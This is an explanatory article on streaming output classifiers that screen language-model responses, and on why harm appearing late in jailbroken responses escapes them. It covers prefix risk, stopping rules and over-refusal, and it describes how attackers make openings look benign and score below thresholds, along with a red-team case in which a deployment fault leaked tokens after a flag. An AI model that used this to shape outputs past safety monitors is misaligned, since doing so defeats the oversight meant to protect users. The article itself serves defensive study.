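# Why output classifiers miss harm that appears late in a jailbroken response

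## What does an output classifier see while a response is being written?

An output classifier is a separate model, or a small component added to an existing one, that judges whether a language model's response is harmful. AI services place it between the model and the user. Many services display a response while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. This is hardest when a response starts out harmless and turns harmful later.

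A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step $i$, the model takes the prompt and the tokens it has written so far, $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one as $t_i$. It then adds $t_i$ to the text and repeats the process. The tokens written so far are called the prefix. The rest of the response does not exist yet, so a checker cannot read it.

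A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The first defence is to check the prompt before the model writes anything, but the prompt doesn't determine what the model will answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and collected 41,944 prompt–response pairs. The label on the prompt (malicious or benign) matched the label on the response (harmful or safe) in 50.46% of the pairs, about what a coin toss would give. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. Part of the mismatch arises because two of the four prompt collections define "malicious" as an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for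 harmful content. But the same prompt also often drew a safe response from one model and a harmful response from another, and a label on the prompt alone can't express that difference.

Most of the mismatches were safe answers to suspicious prompts, but harmless prompts can also get harmful answers. For *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled a training set with 12,837 harmful responses, 160 of them to prompts with no harmful intent. A perfect prompt filter would have let all 160 through. They deliberately enriched the set with answers to harmful prompts, so the proportion is a poor guide to ordinary use.

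### One verdict at the end, or one for every prefix

A full-response classifier gives a single verdict once the response is complete, so it can use all of the text. Li and colleagues point out that the service must then either hold the response back until the verdict arrives, which makes the user wait, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if the verdict is bad, by which time the user may have read it.

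A streaming classifier judges every prefix of a response as the model writes it. A service can imitate this by running a full-response classifier repeatedly on the growing text, but the computation required increases quickly. Alibaba's Qwen Team compared the two approaches using its own classifiers in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team resubmitted the whole accumulated response to the full-response version after every 32 new tokens, so that version processed the opening of a long answer dozens of times. The streaming version processed each token once, and its processing time grew nearly in proportion to the length of the response. Some designs check less often, such as *SentGuard* (2026), which judges the response after each sentence. Compared with waiting for the full response, it reduced the generation of unsafe responses by 64 to 451 tokens on average, depending on the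 benchmark.

Streaming classifiers already run in commercial products. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a streaming classifier can stop a response from Claude 4 or a later model partway, with the stop reason "refusal", after some text has already been sent. Anthropic adds no explanatory message, so the developer's application has to supply one. The application must also remove or rewrite the refused turn before the conversation continues.

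### A single step

HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming classifier openly released by the company Astroware AI, is built on a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). The classifier first reads a short statement of what counts as unsafe, then the user's prompt. It doesn't score either of these, but it needs them as context because the same sentence can be harmless after one question and harmful after another. It then receives the response one token at a time from the model it supervises.

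For each new token the small language model produces a hidden state $h_t$, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the prompt and the response up to that point. A linear layer multiplies this list by a table of learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ for each class, and so arrives at two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The softmax function turns the pair into probabilities that add up to one:

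$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

If the safe score were 0.4 and the unsafe score 1.8, $p_t$ would be about 0.80. A stopping rule then determines whether the response continues. The classifier scores token $t$ while the main model is producing token $t+1$, so the user notices a delay only if classification takes longer than generation. Lenin and colleagues found that classification took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when they supervised 64 responses at once.

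This number can mean different things in similar designs. In HaloGuard, $p_t$ is the probability that the response *so far* is unsafe. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output classifier at Anthropic to predict from each prefix whether the *complete* response will be harmful. The two classifiers should therefore give different numbers for a prefix that is harmless so far but likely to lead to a harmful response.

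### The causal constraint

The model inside a streaming classifier is normally causal, so the hidden state at token $t$ depends only on the prompt and tokens 1 to $t$. Streaming therefore takes little compute, because the classifier never has to recompute earlier states when a new token arrives. If two responses to the same prompt share their first 200 tokens, their first 200 scores are also the same, whatever follows.

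Changing the classifier's architecture would not remove this limit. Even a model that reads in both directions, rerun on each prefix, would see only the text written so far. Prompts don't pose this problem because they arrive complete. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one classifier checks both prompts and responses, even though responses arrive in pieces.

Suppose a reading app's only rule is that answers must not give away the ending of a mystery novel, so "harmful" here means "containing a spoiler". The model writes: "The story opens in a seaside hotel. Everyone suspects the doctor, but the gardener did it." If each word counts as one token, the response has 16 tokens. The onset is the start of the earliest span that makes the response harmful. Here that span is "the gardener did it", so the onset is the thirteenth word. This is a case of late harm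 because safe text comes before the onset. The exposure is the harmful text that the user has already seen when the classifier stops the response. If the app shows each word as soon as it is written and the classifier stops the response after "did", the exposure is three words, which is enough to spoil the book.

Now suppose the model was going to write "but the gardener finds a second letter", which gives nothing away. Stopping after "gardener" would be a false stop, which means blocking a response that would have stayed safe. The two versions share their first 14 words, so they get the same scores up to that point. However good the classifier is, it may not be able to tell from a prefix like this whether the full response will be safe.

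Under the definition that Lenin and colleagues use, when a response first declines and then supplies the forbidden content, the onset of harm is where that content begins.

How much harmful text a user receives also depends on the software around the classifier. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to attack their system, and one submission at first looked like a complete success. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the deployment let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

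### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule, which Sharma and colleagues use, ends the response at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. Its weakness is that one spurious high score ends a safe response, and the risk of this grows with the response's length. If each token of a safe response had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of a spurious high score, a thousand-token response would end early almost one time in ten. The true figure would differ because the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent.

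Other rules therefore require more evidence. The streaming classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* flags a response only when it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe. Li and colleagues instead stop once $k$ tokens have crossed the threshold, whether or not they are consecutive. Suppose seven tokens score 0.10, 0.82, 0.30, 0.74, 0.20, 0.76 and 0.79, and the threshold is 0.70. The single-threshold rule stops at the second token, a count of three stops at the sixth, and the two-in-a-row rule stops at the seventh.

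Requiring more flags before stopping a response reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. As Li and colleagues raised $k$, the share of flagged responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to about 98%, while the share of harmful responses that the classifier caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They leave the choice of $k$ to the provider, but suggest a low value for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. A rule that needs three high scores in a row also cannot stop a harmful response of two tokens, so HaloGuard's English version combines two rules. It stops on one token scoring at or above 0.975, or on two consecutive tokens scoring at or above 0.70.

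Under all these rules, a blocked response stays blocked even if its score drops three tokens later, because the service has already cut it off and the later tokens never reach the user. Sharma and colleagues built this into training. By the end of training, the prediction at each token is the highest score the response has reached so far.

### Measuring how well it works

Researchers score classifiers on responses that people or other models have labelled as harmful or safe. The first four rows of the table use a test set of 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. The classifier flags 120 responses, of which 80 are harmful. The last two rows cover a whole service and use separate counts.

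| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | harmful share of the flagged responses | 80 of 120 = 67% |
| Recall | flagged share of the harmful responses | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R) | 73% |
| False positive rate | flagged share of the safe responses | 40 of 900 = 4.4% |
| Attack success rate | share of jailbreak attempts that still deliver a harmful answer | 6 of 200 = 3% |
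| Over-refusal rate | share of acceptable exchanges that the service wrongly blocks | 10 of 2,000 = 0.5% |

Some papers give the miss rate, which is 100% minus recall: a small classifier in *Predict, Don't React* has a miss rate of 3.5%.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is in the test set. Over six English benchmarks with 12,347 responses, HaloGuard 2.0 reached a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 80.5%, with a false positive rate of 14.3%. Nearly half of those responses were harmful, compared with 3.66% in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues. If HaloGuard kept the same recall and false positive rate on a stream with that little harm, only about 18 of every 100 responses it stopped would be harmful. Benchmark designers pick difficult safe examples, so the false positive rate on everyday questions is probably lower, but a provider can learn very little from precision on a balanced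 benchmark about how many users the classifier will interrupt.

Attack success rates also need careful interpretation, because they depend on which attacks the testers try and what they count as a harmful answer. When Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their human testers, a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave harmful answers 14% of the time. A classifier on the prompts cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. In a second evaluation, with machine-generated attacks, the model gave harmful answers 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% with them. The rates without classifiers differ so much largely because the second evaluation kept only attacks that had worked on a model without safety training, whereas many of the human testers had reworded their questions until the meaning changed.

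A service that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate. The prototype behind the 0.5% result refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version reduced false positives to about 1.74% and did even better on the same attack prompts, but the testers never had a chance to tailor their attacks to it.

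Papers on streaming classifiers most often quote F1, which doesn't measure when a classifier flags a response. A classifier that flags a harmful response at its last token scores the same as one that flags it as soon as the harm begins. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming classifier's F1 is on average only about two points lower than that of the full-response version. The Qwen Team tested timing separately by having human annotators mark the earliest unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses. The classifier's first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of them. In the rest, it came either too early, while the text was still safe, or too late to prevent exposure, and both count as correct under F1.

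## Why can a safe-looking opening fail to reveal the harm that follows?

A harmful response can open safely in several ways, and they differ in how much harm a classifier could prevent. In the reading app example, the only rule is that answers must not give away the ending of a mystery novel. A perfect streaming classifier for this app would immediately and correctly judge whether the text so far breaks the rule and how likely the rest is to break it, but it still couldn't read text that the model hasn't written.

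### Three kinds of late harm

**Localised harm** is confined to a single late passage. For example, a response might describe the hotel and its guests for two paragraphs, then name the murderer. Those two paragraphs don't help the reader identify the murderer, so a perfect classifier can let them through and stop the response where the harm begins, or a word or two later if the sentence could still turn out harmless.

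Some delay is unavoidable when the evidence builds up over several tokens. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, worked this out for hallucinations, passages in which a model makes things up. Itkin treats the onset as a change point, where a stream of measurements begins to follow a different distribution. Classical theory then sets an approximate lower limit on the average delay between the change and the alarm:

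$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average number of tokens between false alarms, and $D$ is the average amount of evidence that each token after the onset supplies. In Itkin's measurements, $D$ was about 3.5, so a detector that raises one false alarm per 100 tokens needs at least 1.3 tokens on average to detect an onset. The best real detector caught fewer than a third of the onsets and needed 11 to 13 tokens for those it caught. Harmful passages may be easier or harder to spot than hallucinations, but fewer false alarms still mean a longer minimum delay.

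Real classifiers can also stop too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two streaming classifiers, one from the Qwen Team and one from Li and colleagues, tended to stop before that token. The paper attributes this to sensitive keywords. That is plausible, but a test on harmful responses can't distinguish a reaction to a keyword from a correct prediction of harm, because both lead to an early stop. Distinguishing them would require testing safe responses with similar openings. The Qwen Team's own timing test is also a weak test of late harm because, according to *Predict, Don't React*, the annotators marked the first sentence in 91% of the responses.

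**Retroactive harm** arises when a later passage changes what an earlier one means. Suppose the response lists the novel's six suspects in an order that looks random, describes the hotel, and ends with "I put the murderer first." The list was harmless until the last word made it a spoiler. The perfect classifier had no good reason to stop the list, since most lists of suspects aren't followed by such a clue. Stopping the response after the clue appears doesn't remove the list from the screen. With localised harm, exposure grows token by token from the onset, but here one word makes the whole list count as exposure. Even if the app checks each word before displaying it and holds back "first", a reader who sees the response break off after "I put the murderer" will probably suspect the first or last name on the list.

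It is also unclear where the harm begins in such a response. One annotator might choose the final sentence, because the response is safe without it, and another might choose the list, because the murderer's name appears there. If the list counts as the onset, even a perfect classifier can't recognise it until the final sentence.

**Distributed harm** comes from parts that are each acceptable. In five separate places the response mentions that the doctor was in London, that the cook had a broken arm, and so on, until the gardener is the only suspect left. *SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate software screen by screen, gives an exact condition for harm of this kind. If $I$ is the instruction and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the screens, then

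$$\text{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \qquad \text{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \qquad \text{harm}(I, o_1, \dots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

The same condition fits the mystery example if $I$ is the prompt and the $o_i$ are the sentences of the response.

People easily recognise harm that builds up across several parts when they see the whole. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed complete videos to one group of participants and the separate parts, in shuffled order, to another. For harmful videos whose meaning builds up over successive scenes, participants called the complete video harmful in 96.25% of judgements, and the parts harmful in 2.5%. The researchers generated these videos so that the harm would emerge only from the whole, so the result doesn't show how common such harm is, in video or in text. But they found a similar gap with real videos from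 social media.

Retroactive and distributed harm are both forms of implicit harm, which no single word or sentence shows and which follows only from context or from the parts taken together. A classifier that scores each sentence separately will miss it. The perfect classifier judges the whole prefix, so it can stop the response at the fifth clue. How much harm this prevents depends on how much the first four clues, which are already on the screen, reveal without the fifth. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes between cumulative and compositional privacy harm. In cumulative harm, each step adds some risk that a reviewer could notice. In compositional harm, a reviewer of any single step would rightly find nothing wrong, and the harm occurs only if every step takes place. A classifier can act partway through cumulative harm. It has no grounds to block strictly compositional harm until the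 last step, but blocking that step prevents all of the harm. The murder clues fall between the two, because each one narrows the possibilities a little.

### Prefix risk

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish detecting a failure that has already begun from warning of one before it begins. A warning requires a forecast, and the quantity to forecast is the prefix risk: the probability, given the prompt and the prefix, that the completed response will be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* defines it as the expected verdict over possible endings. In slightly simplified notation,

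$$R(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\,J(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde{y})\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix up to token $t$, $\tilde{y}$ is a possible ending, $q$ gives the probability of each ending, and $J$ is a judge's verdict on the completed response, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful. If the judge answers only 0 or 1, $R$ is simply the share of endings that are harmful, weighted by their probability. The classifier in that paper learns to predict $R$ from sampled endings.

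The prefix risk describes the opening, whatever ending the model writes. If most endings are harmless, the risk is low even for a response that turns out to be harmful. The risk also depends on the model through $q$, so the same opening is riskier when it comes from a model with weak safety training.

As the response grows, the risk changes in a particular way. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$, and $R_{t+1}(v)$ is the risk after that token, then

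$$R_t = \sum_v p(v)\, R_{t+1}(v).$$

The risk of harm at any point in a response is the average of the risks after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. A perfect forecast can therefore jump from 10% to 100% at a single token, if that token had a 10% chance of being chosen and any other would have reduced the risk to zero. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes statistical methods for finding tokens where a different choice abruptly shifts the distribution of final outcomes.

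### A response and its safe twin

Suppose a reader asks the app what the novel is like, and the model writes a 200-token response. The first 120 tokens describe the hotel and the guests. The onset is token 121, where the response begins to reveal the murderer. Another response is identical up to token 120 but then safely discusses the author's style. The two form a matched pair, which is a harmful and a safe response to the same prompt, so only the text of the responses distinguishes them. If the model would continue this opening with a harmful ending 10% of the time, the prefix risk at token 120 is 10%.

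The twin responses get the same scores up to token 120 because they share a prefix. A classifier with some randomness might stop one and pass the other, but it would be equally likely to do the reverse.

Out of 100 responses with this opening, about ten will be harmful. If the classifier stops all 100 at token 120, it prevents about ten spoilers and makes about 90 false stops. If it stops a random 50, it prevents about five spoilers and makes about 45 false stops. However good the classifier is, about nine out of ten stops at this point will be false.

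Safe-looking openings are common in responses on sensitive subjects. Lenin and colleagues point out that a response which announces a first step may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A classifier may interrupt a legitimate lesson if it stops the response immediately, or let the procedure through if it waits until it is certain.

### When is it worth stopping?

Let $C$ be the cost of a false stop and $H$ the cost of delivering a harmful response. At a prefix with risk $r$, stopping is a mistake with probability $1-r$, so its expected cost is $(1-r)C$. Letting the response run to the end has an expected cost of $rH$. Stopping is cheaper when

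$$rH > (1-r)C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad r > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If a harmful response is four times as bad as a false stop, then $H = 4C$ and the threshold is 20%. The opening in the example has a risk of 10%, so even a perfect forecaster should let it pass. For 100 such responses, stopping them all would mean 90 false stops, a loss of $90C$, while letting them through would mean ten spoilers, a loss of $40C$. Those ten spoilers don't mean the forecast was wrong.

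Stopping at token 120 would be justified only if a harmful response were more than nine times as bad as a false stop. For very severe harm, a provider might set $H$ at $999C$, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. The classifier would then stop this opening, along with many that are much less suspicious. Among openings just above the threshold, it would interrupt almost a thousand safe responses for every harmful one.

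Few providers can give exact figures for $C$ and $H$. De Negri and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to meet a maximum error rate instead. They limit the share of healthy responses that trigger an alarm, but say that for harmful content a provider may prefer to limit the share of failures it misses.

### Small errors add up

A real classifier only estimates the risk, and it can make a mistake at every token. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of the tokens in safe responses. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a 200-token response would be

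$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

A streaming classifier therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate per token. Itkin calculates that keeping false alarms to 1% of responses, at about 120 tokens each, requires a rate of roughly 0.01% per token. De Negri and colleagues calculate that random flags at about that rate would trigger an alarm in 5% of one model's healthy responses, which were longer.

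In practice the errors are not independent, because consecutive prefixes are nearly identical. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response about preventing overdoses, which a classifier may block at the word "overdose". The word stays in the prefix, so it can also raise the scores of later tokens, and false flags therefore tend to cluster. At a false-flag rate of 0.1% per token, a thousand safe responses of 200 tokens each would contain 200 false flags. These would stop 20% of the responses if each fell in a different one, but no more than 2% if they came in runs of ten, so a provider can't work out how many safe responses will be stopped from the per-token rate alone.

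Clustering also weakens the rule that requires two flags in a row, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses to avoid false stops. If errors were independent, the rule would cut false stops in the example from 18% of safe responses to about 0.02%. If every false flag instead had an even chance of being followed by another, the rule would only halve false stops, from about 10% to about 5%. The rule also delays every correct stop by at least one token.

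Requiring more consecutive flags before an alarm doesn't produce earlier warnings either. De Negri and colleagues tested this on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. They required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flags and reset the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 5%. Requiring more flags allowed a lower threshold, so the monitor flagged more tokens, but it had to wait for the full run of flags before raising an alarm. For one monitor, the median alarm came 76 tokens after the loop began when it required one flag, 78 when it required 16, and 103 when it required 64.

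A better way to deal with clustering is to count false alarms per response. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. They then choose the threshold using a set of complete, labelled sequences. If $n$ is the number of safe sequences in that set, $\hat{R}$ the share of them that trigger an alarm, and $\epsilon$ the highest acceptable risk, their simpler method requires

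$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

With 999 safe responses and a false-alarm target of 1%, at most nine may trigger an alarm. The calculation allows tokens to depend on one another, but it assumes that the responses seen in use resemble those 999, including in length. In the repetition study, the share of tokens falsely flagged rose as healthy responses got longer, so a threshold chosen on short answers could interrupt long ones too often.

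### What a jailbreak changes

In a jailbreak, a safe-looking opening may be deliberate, because the attacker has some influence over it and wants it to resemble the start of a harmless answer. *FreoStream* makes the general point that harmful intent is often hidden among benign tokens, so a classifier without the later text can't reliably identify it.

A 10% risk of harm after a given opening may be the average of two very different groups. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain the same opening. In 900, an ordinary user asked an ordinary question, and ten of these end in harm. The other 100 are jailbreaks, and 90 of these end in harm. Overall, 100 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, or 10%. A classifier that could distinguish the jailbreaks by their prompts would put their risk at 90% and the risk of the rest at about 1%. With a threshold of 20%, it would stop all 100 jailbreaks, including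 only ten that would not have ended in harm. If the attacker has made the prompts look ordinary as well, the classifier assigns a 10% risk to every conversation and lets all 1,000 through.

Jailbreaks also undermine calibration. A provider can choose a threshold that misses only 5% of the harmful responses in its own collection, but that rate may not hold for harmful responses that an attacker has shaped to score below the threshold. The limit on false alarms is less affected because attackers don't change what ordinary users ask.

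### What training can and cannot add

Classifiers make many mistakes even when no text is missing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave more than 30 AI models complete videos to judge, and even the best found fewer than 45% of the harmful ones, although people recognised nearly all of them. Training on similar examples then improved the strongest models' accuracy by more than 60 percentage points by teaching them to use information that was already in the videos.

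For text, too, access to the ending is of little use to a classifier that can't interpret it. In the *FreoStream* experiments, the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard let about 17% of jailbreak attempts succeed, averaged over four types of attack. The full-response version of the same size read the entire answer but let about 30% succeed, mainly because it did very badly on one type. Schirmer and colleagues found that a classifier trained to judge individual tokens caught nearly all the harmful responses in one collection, while Llama Guard, a more general safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another. They conclude that a monitor is only as good as the signal it receives. The two collections differ, so training may not account for the whole gap.

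Training can therefore teach a classifier to connect distant clues, take the prompt into account, and estimate the prefix risk more accurately. Matched pairs help measure whether it uses the response at all. But for the opening in the example, the best a trained classifier can do is give both twins a score of 10%.

De Negri and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to predict repetition loops with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On two models the median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began, so some failures can be detected in advance. On a third model, Mistral, it came after the loop had started. Retraining a copy of the layers below the probe made the alarm slightly earlier, but it was still 44 to 76 tokens late. The researchers point out that such training can make information easier to read but can't add information that the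 response so far doesn't contain.

*AERIC* (2026) argues that the hidden states of the model writing the response can contain information about what comes next that is hard to recover from the visible text. If so, a classifier that reads the hidden states could estimate the risk better than one that reads only the text. But even that classifier couldn't tell the twins apart before token 121. If the same model writes both from the same prompt, its hidden states are identical up to that point, and the responses diverge only because the next token is chosen at random.

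### Is late harm harmless until its onset?

One could object that none of this matters much. If the first 120 tokens are safe, the classifier can let them through at no cost and stop the response when the harm begins. The threshold of 20% came from assuming that a response which passes at token 120 will run to the end. If the classifier can still stop it later, $H$ should be replaced by $h$, the cost of what the user has received by then:

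$$r > \frac{C}{C+h}.$$

The objection is largely right for localised harm. Suppose the classifier recognises the harm at token 125, and the five tokens the user has seen since token 120 do a quarter of the damage. Then $h = H/4 = C$, and the threshold for stopping at token 120 rises from 20% to 50%. The table compares the policies for 100 responses with the example opening.

| Policy | False stops | Harmful responses | Total cost |
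|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every response at token 120 | 90 | none delivered | $90C$ |
| Let every response finish | 0 | 10 delivered in full | $40C$ |
| Stop the harmful ones at token 125 | 0 | 10 delivered in part | $10C$ |

Waiting is the best policy here, but only if the classifier recognises the harm quickly and the first few harmful tokens are of little use. Those tokens may be of little use in a long procedure whose early steps achieve nothing by themselves, but a spoiler such as "the gardener did it" is complete in four words.

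The objection fails when the harm is retroactive. By the time the key appears, the list of suspects is already on the screen, so $h$ is as large as $H$ and the threshold goes back to 20%. The list only seemed harmless because the reader didn't yet have the key. Waiting allows as much harm as having no classifier, but at a risk of 10% it still has the lower expected loss. The perfect forecaster therefore lets the opening through, and one response in ten does its full harm.

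For distributed harm, the objection holds if the earlier parts are useless without the last one, because the classifier can then wait for the final part and block it. In the mystery, though, four of the five clues leave two suspects and an even chance of guessing correctly. If that does half as much harm as a full spoiler, $h = 2C$ and the threshold is one third. But a reader who has already ruled out the fifth suspect can identify the murderer from those four clues, before the response contains anything for the classifier to flag.

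## Do streaming classifiers read the response or guess from the prompt?

A streaming classifier receives the user's prompt before the first token of the response. The prompt is useful context, but it also allows a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data without solving the real task. If harmful prompts in the training data usually come with harmful responses, a classifier can do well by classifying the prompt and repeating that label at every token. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 largely did this.

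Suppose nearly every spoiler in the reading app's training data answers the question "Who did it?" and names the murderer immediately. A classifier could learn to flag any answer to this question, including "I'd rather not spoil it." It would then miss a spoiler in an answer to "What is the hotel like?" Such a classifier offers little protection against jailbreaks. Providers add an output classifier to catch what the prompt filter misses, but if both rely on the prompt, an innocent-looking prompt gets past both.

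### A corpus in which harm comes first

The first training corpus for HaloGuard contained 478,532 responses from several language models. The harmful answers came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. Only 3,122 (2.2%) of the 144,721 unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm, and the rest were harmful from the first token.

The label of a safe response never changes either, so in 99.3% of the corpus the correct label was the same at every token. The classifier could therefore predict a label at the start and keep it, with very little penalty for not learning when a response turns harmful.

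A classifier that looked only at the prompt probably would not have minimised its training error, although Lenin and colleagues conclude that it could. The part of the corpus built around harmful subjects held 264,059 responses, and at least 45% of them were safe, including refusals, so this classifier would have got many of them wrong. It would have done much better by also using the first few words of the response, which usually show whether the model is refusing, but it would still have ignored almost all of the response.

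### The matched-pair test

The researchers generated 332 matched pairs to find out what the classifier had learned. In each pair, the unsafe response turns harmful partway through. They fixed this test set before generating any corrective training data, and it shares no prompts with that data.

The classifier handles a pair correctly if it flags the unsafe response and lets the safe one finish. Even if the two responses share an opening, a classifier that reliably flagged harm once it appeared, and not before, would get every pair right.

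The table gives the results for the base model, which was trained only on the first corpus. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the expected results if the classifier flagged as many safe responses and as many unsafe ones as it actually did, but judged each twin independently of the other.

| Responses flagged | Pairs | Share | Share if decisions were independent |
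|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 46 | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% | 27.3% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% | 18.5% |

Lenin and colleagues argue that a classifier that reads responses would sometimes get a pair backwards, so one that gets zero pairs backwards must be deciding from the prompt, which both twins share.

The classifier never flagged only the safe twin, but that is weak evidence by itself because a perfect classifier wouldn't either. A perfect classifier would also flag only the harmful twin in every pair, whereas this one gave both twins the same verdict in 86% of pairs. If its mistakes had come from misreading individual responses, it should have flagged only the safe twin in about 61 pairs. Since it never did, the mistakes came from something the twins share.

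The response did have some influence, since the 46 correct pairs would otherwise be hard to explain. The pattern fits a score that depends mostly on the prompt and rises slightly when the response is harmful. Both twins would then usually land on the same side of the threshold. Occasionally the increase would push the unsafe twin over the threshold, but nothing would push over only the safe one.

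The first flag also came too early on the unsafe responses, a median of 40 tokens before the onset. This is a mistake even when harm follows, because HaloGuard is meant to judge only the text so far. The base model wasn't reliably predicting harm either. It flagged 198 of the unsafe responses, and in 152 of those cases it also flagged the safe twin. In a test with only harmful responses, its early flags could have been mistaken for accurate predictions.

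However, the twins may share more than a prompt. In the corrective data, which came from the same pipeline, they also have similar vocabulary and length. A classifier that reacted to sensitive words in the response could therefore treat both twins alike without relying much on the prompt.

Another measurement makes the prompt the more likely cause. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4% of the false positives on public benchmarks occurred within the first three tokens. At the first token, the score was 0.59 on safe responses that the classifier would wrongly flag and 0.24 on those it would pass. Lenin and colleagues say this gap can only come from the prompt. The classifier has seen only one token of the response by then, though an opening word such as "Sure" might explain a little of the gap. The other 62.6% of the false positives came later and may have had different causes. A more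 direct test would keep the response fixed and change the prompt.

False stops with different causes need different training data. Some classifiers stop a photography lesson at the word "shoot", or a legitimate medical answer because it comes close to the limit of what a policy allows. Training on more safe examples of these kinds can help. According to Lenin and colleagues, it doesn't fix false stops caused by the prompt. To fix those, the classifier needs training data with both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

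### Labels that change partway through

One part of the remedy is to label each token according to where the harm begins. If the onset of an unsafe response is token $o$, the label of token $t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the response is safe, or } t < o \\ 1 & \text{if the response is unsafe and } t \ge o. \end{cases}$$

For the first corpus, a judge model quoted the earliest span that made a response unsafe, and the position of that quote marked the onset of harm. When two judges disagreed about a response, the researchers left it out of the training calculation. Other classifiers get their token labels in other ways, such as from sampled continuations.

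They also made mistakes near the onset more expensive. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is a weighted average over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{CE}(y_t, p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

As before, $p_t$ is the classifier's unsafe score. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. A token's weight $w_t$ is normally 1, but in responses that change from safe to unsafe, it rises to $\lambda$ for tokens up to 16 tokens before or after the onset. The value of $\lambda$ was 5 in the first phase of training and 3 in the second.

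In a 200-token response whose spoiler begins at token 121, the window covers the 33 tokens from 105 to 137. These tokens would carry about 17% of the response's total weight if all tokens were weighted equally, but with $\lambda = 5$ they carry about half, so errors near the change add much more to the training loss.

But the base model had already been trained with onset labels and the fivefold weight, and it still relied on the prompt. The extra weight applied to only 3,122 of nearly half a million responses, so even with precise labels, the model had too few examples of the change to learn to notice it.

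Where such changes do occur, onset labels seem to help mainly with timing. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes ToRA, a streaming classifier for language models that run locally. ToRA learned from onsets that a teacher model had identified. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 83.6% of 813 unsafe responses, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A pilot version trained without those onsets caught 85.0%, but its median delay was 25 tokens. The pilot was a single training run, so the small difference in detection means little, but the difference in delay is large.

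### Safe and unsafe twins

Lenin and colleagues built a second, corrective corpus of 106,043 responses, split almost equally between safe and unsafe. Of the unsafe responses, 51.2% begin with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal.

The HaloGuard researchers started from the base model's errors on their own development data and on six public benchmarks. They checked 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate model and judged about two thirds to be genuine. In 19.4% the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the benchmark applied a different policy from HaloGuard's, with some overlap between the categories. The researchers sorted the genuine errors into types and generated new examples from each type.

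Each safe response in the new corpus is paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, similar in wording and length. A classifier that judges only by the prompt or topic will give both responses the same label and get one of them wrong.

An earlier experiment shows why the unsafe twins are necessary. The researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points. The classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe. In the reading app, this would be like labelling thousands of answers about the gardener as safe without including any spoilers about him. The classifier could most easily learn that any mention of the gardener is fine, which would reduce false stops without requiring it to read what the answer gives away.

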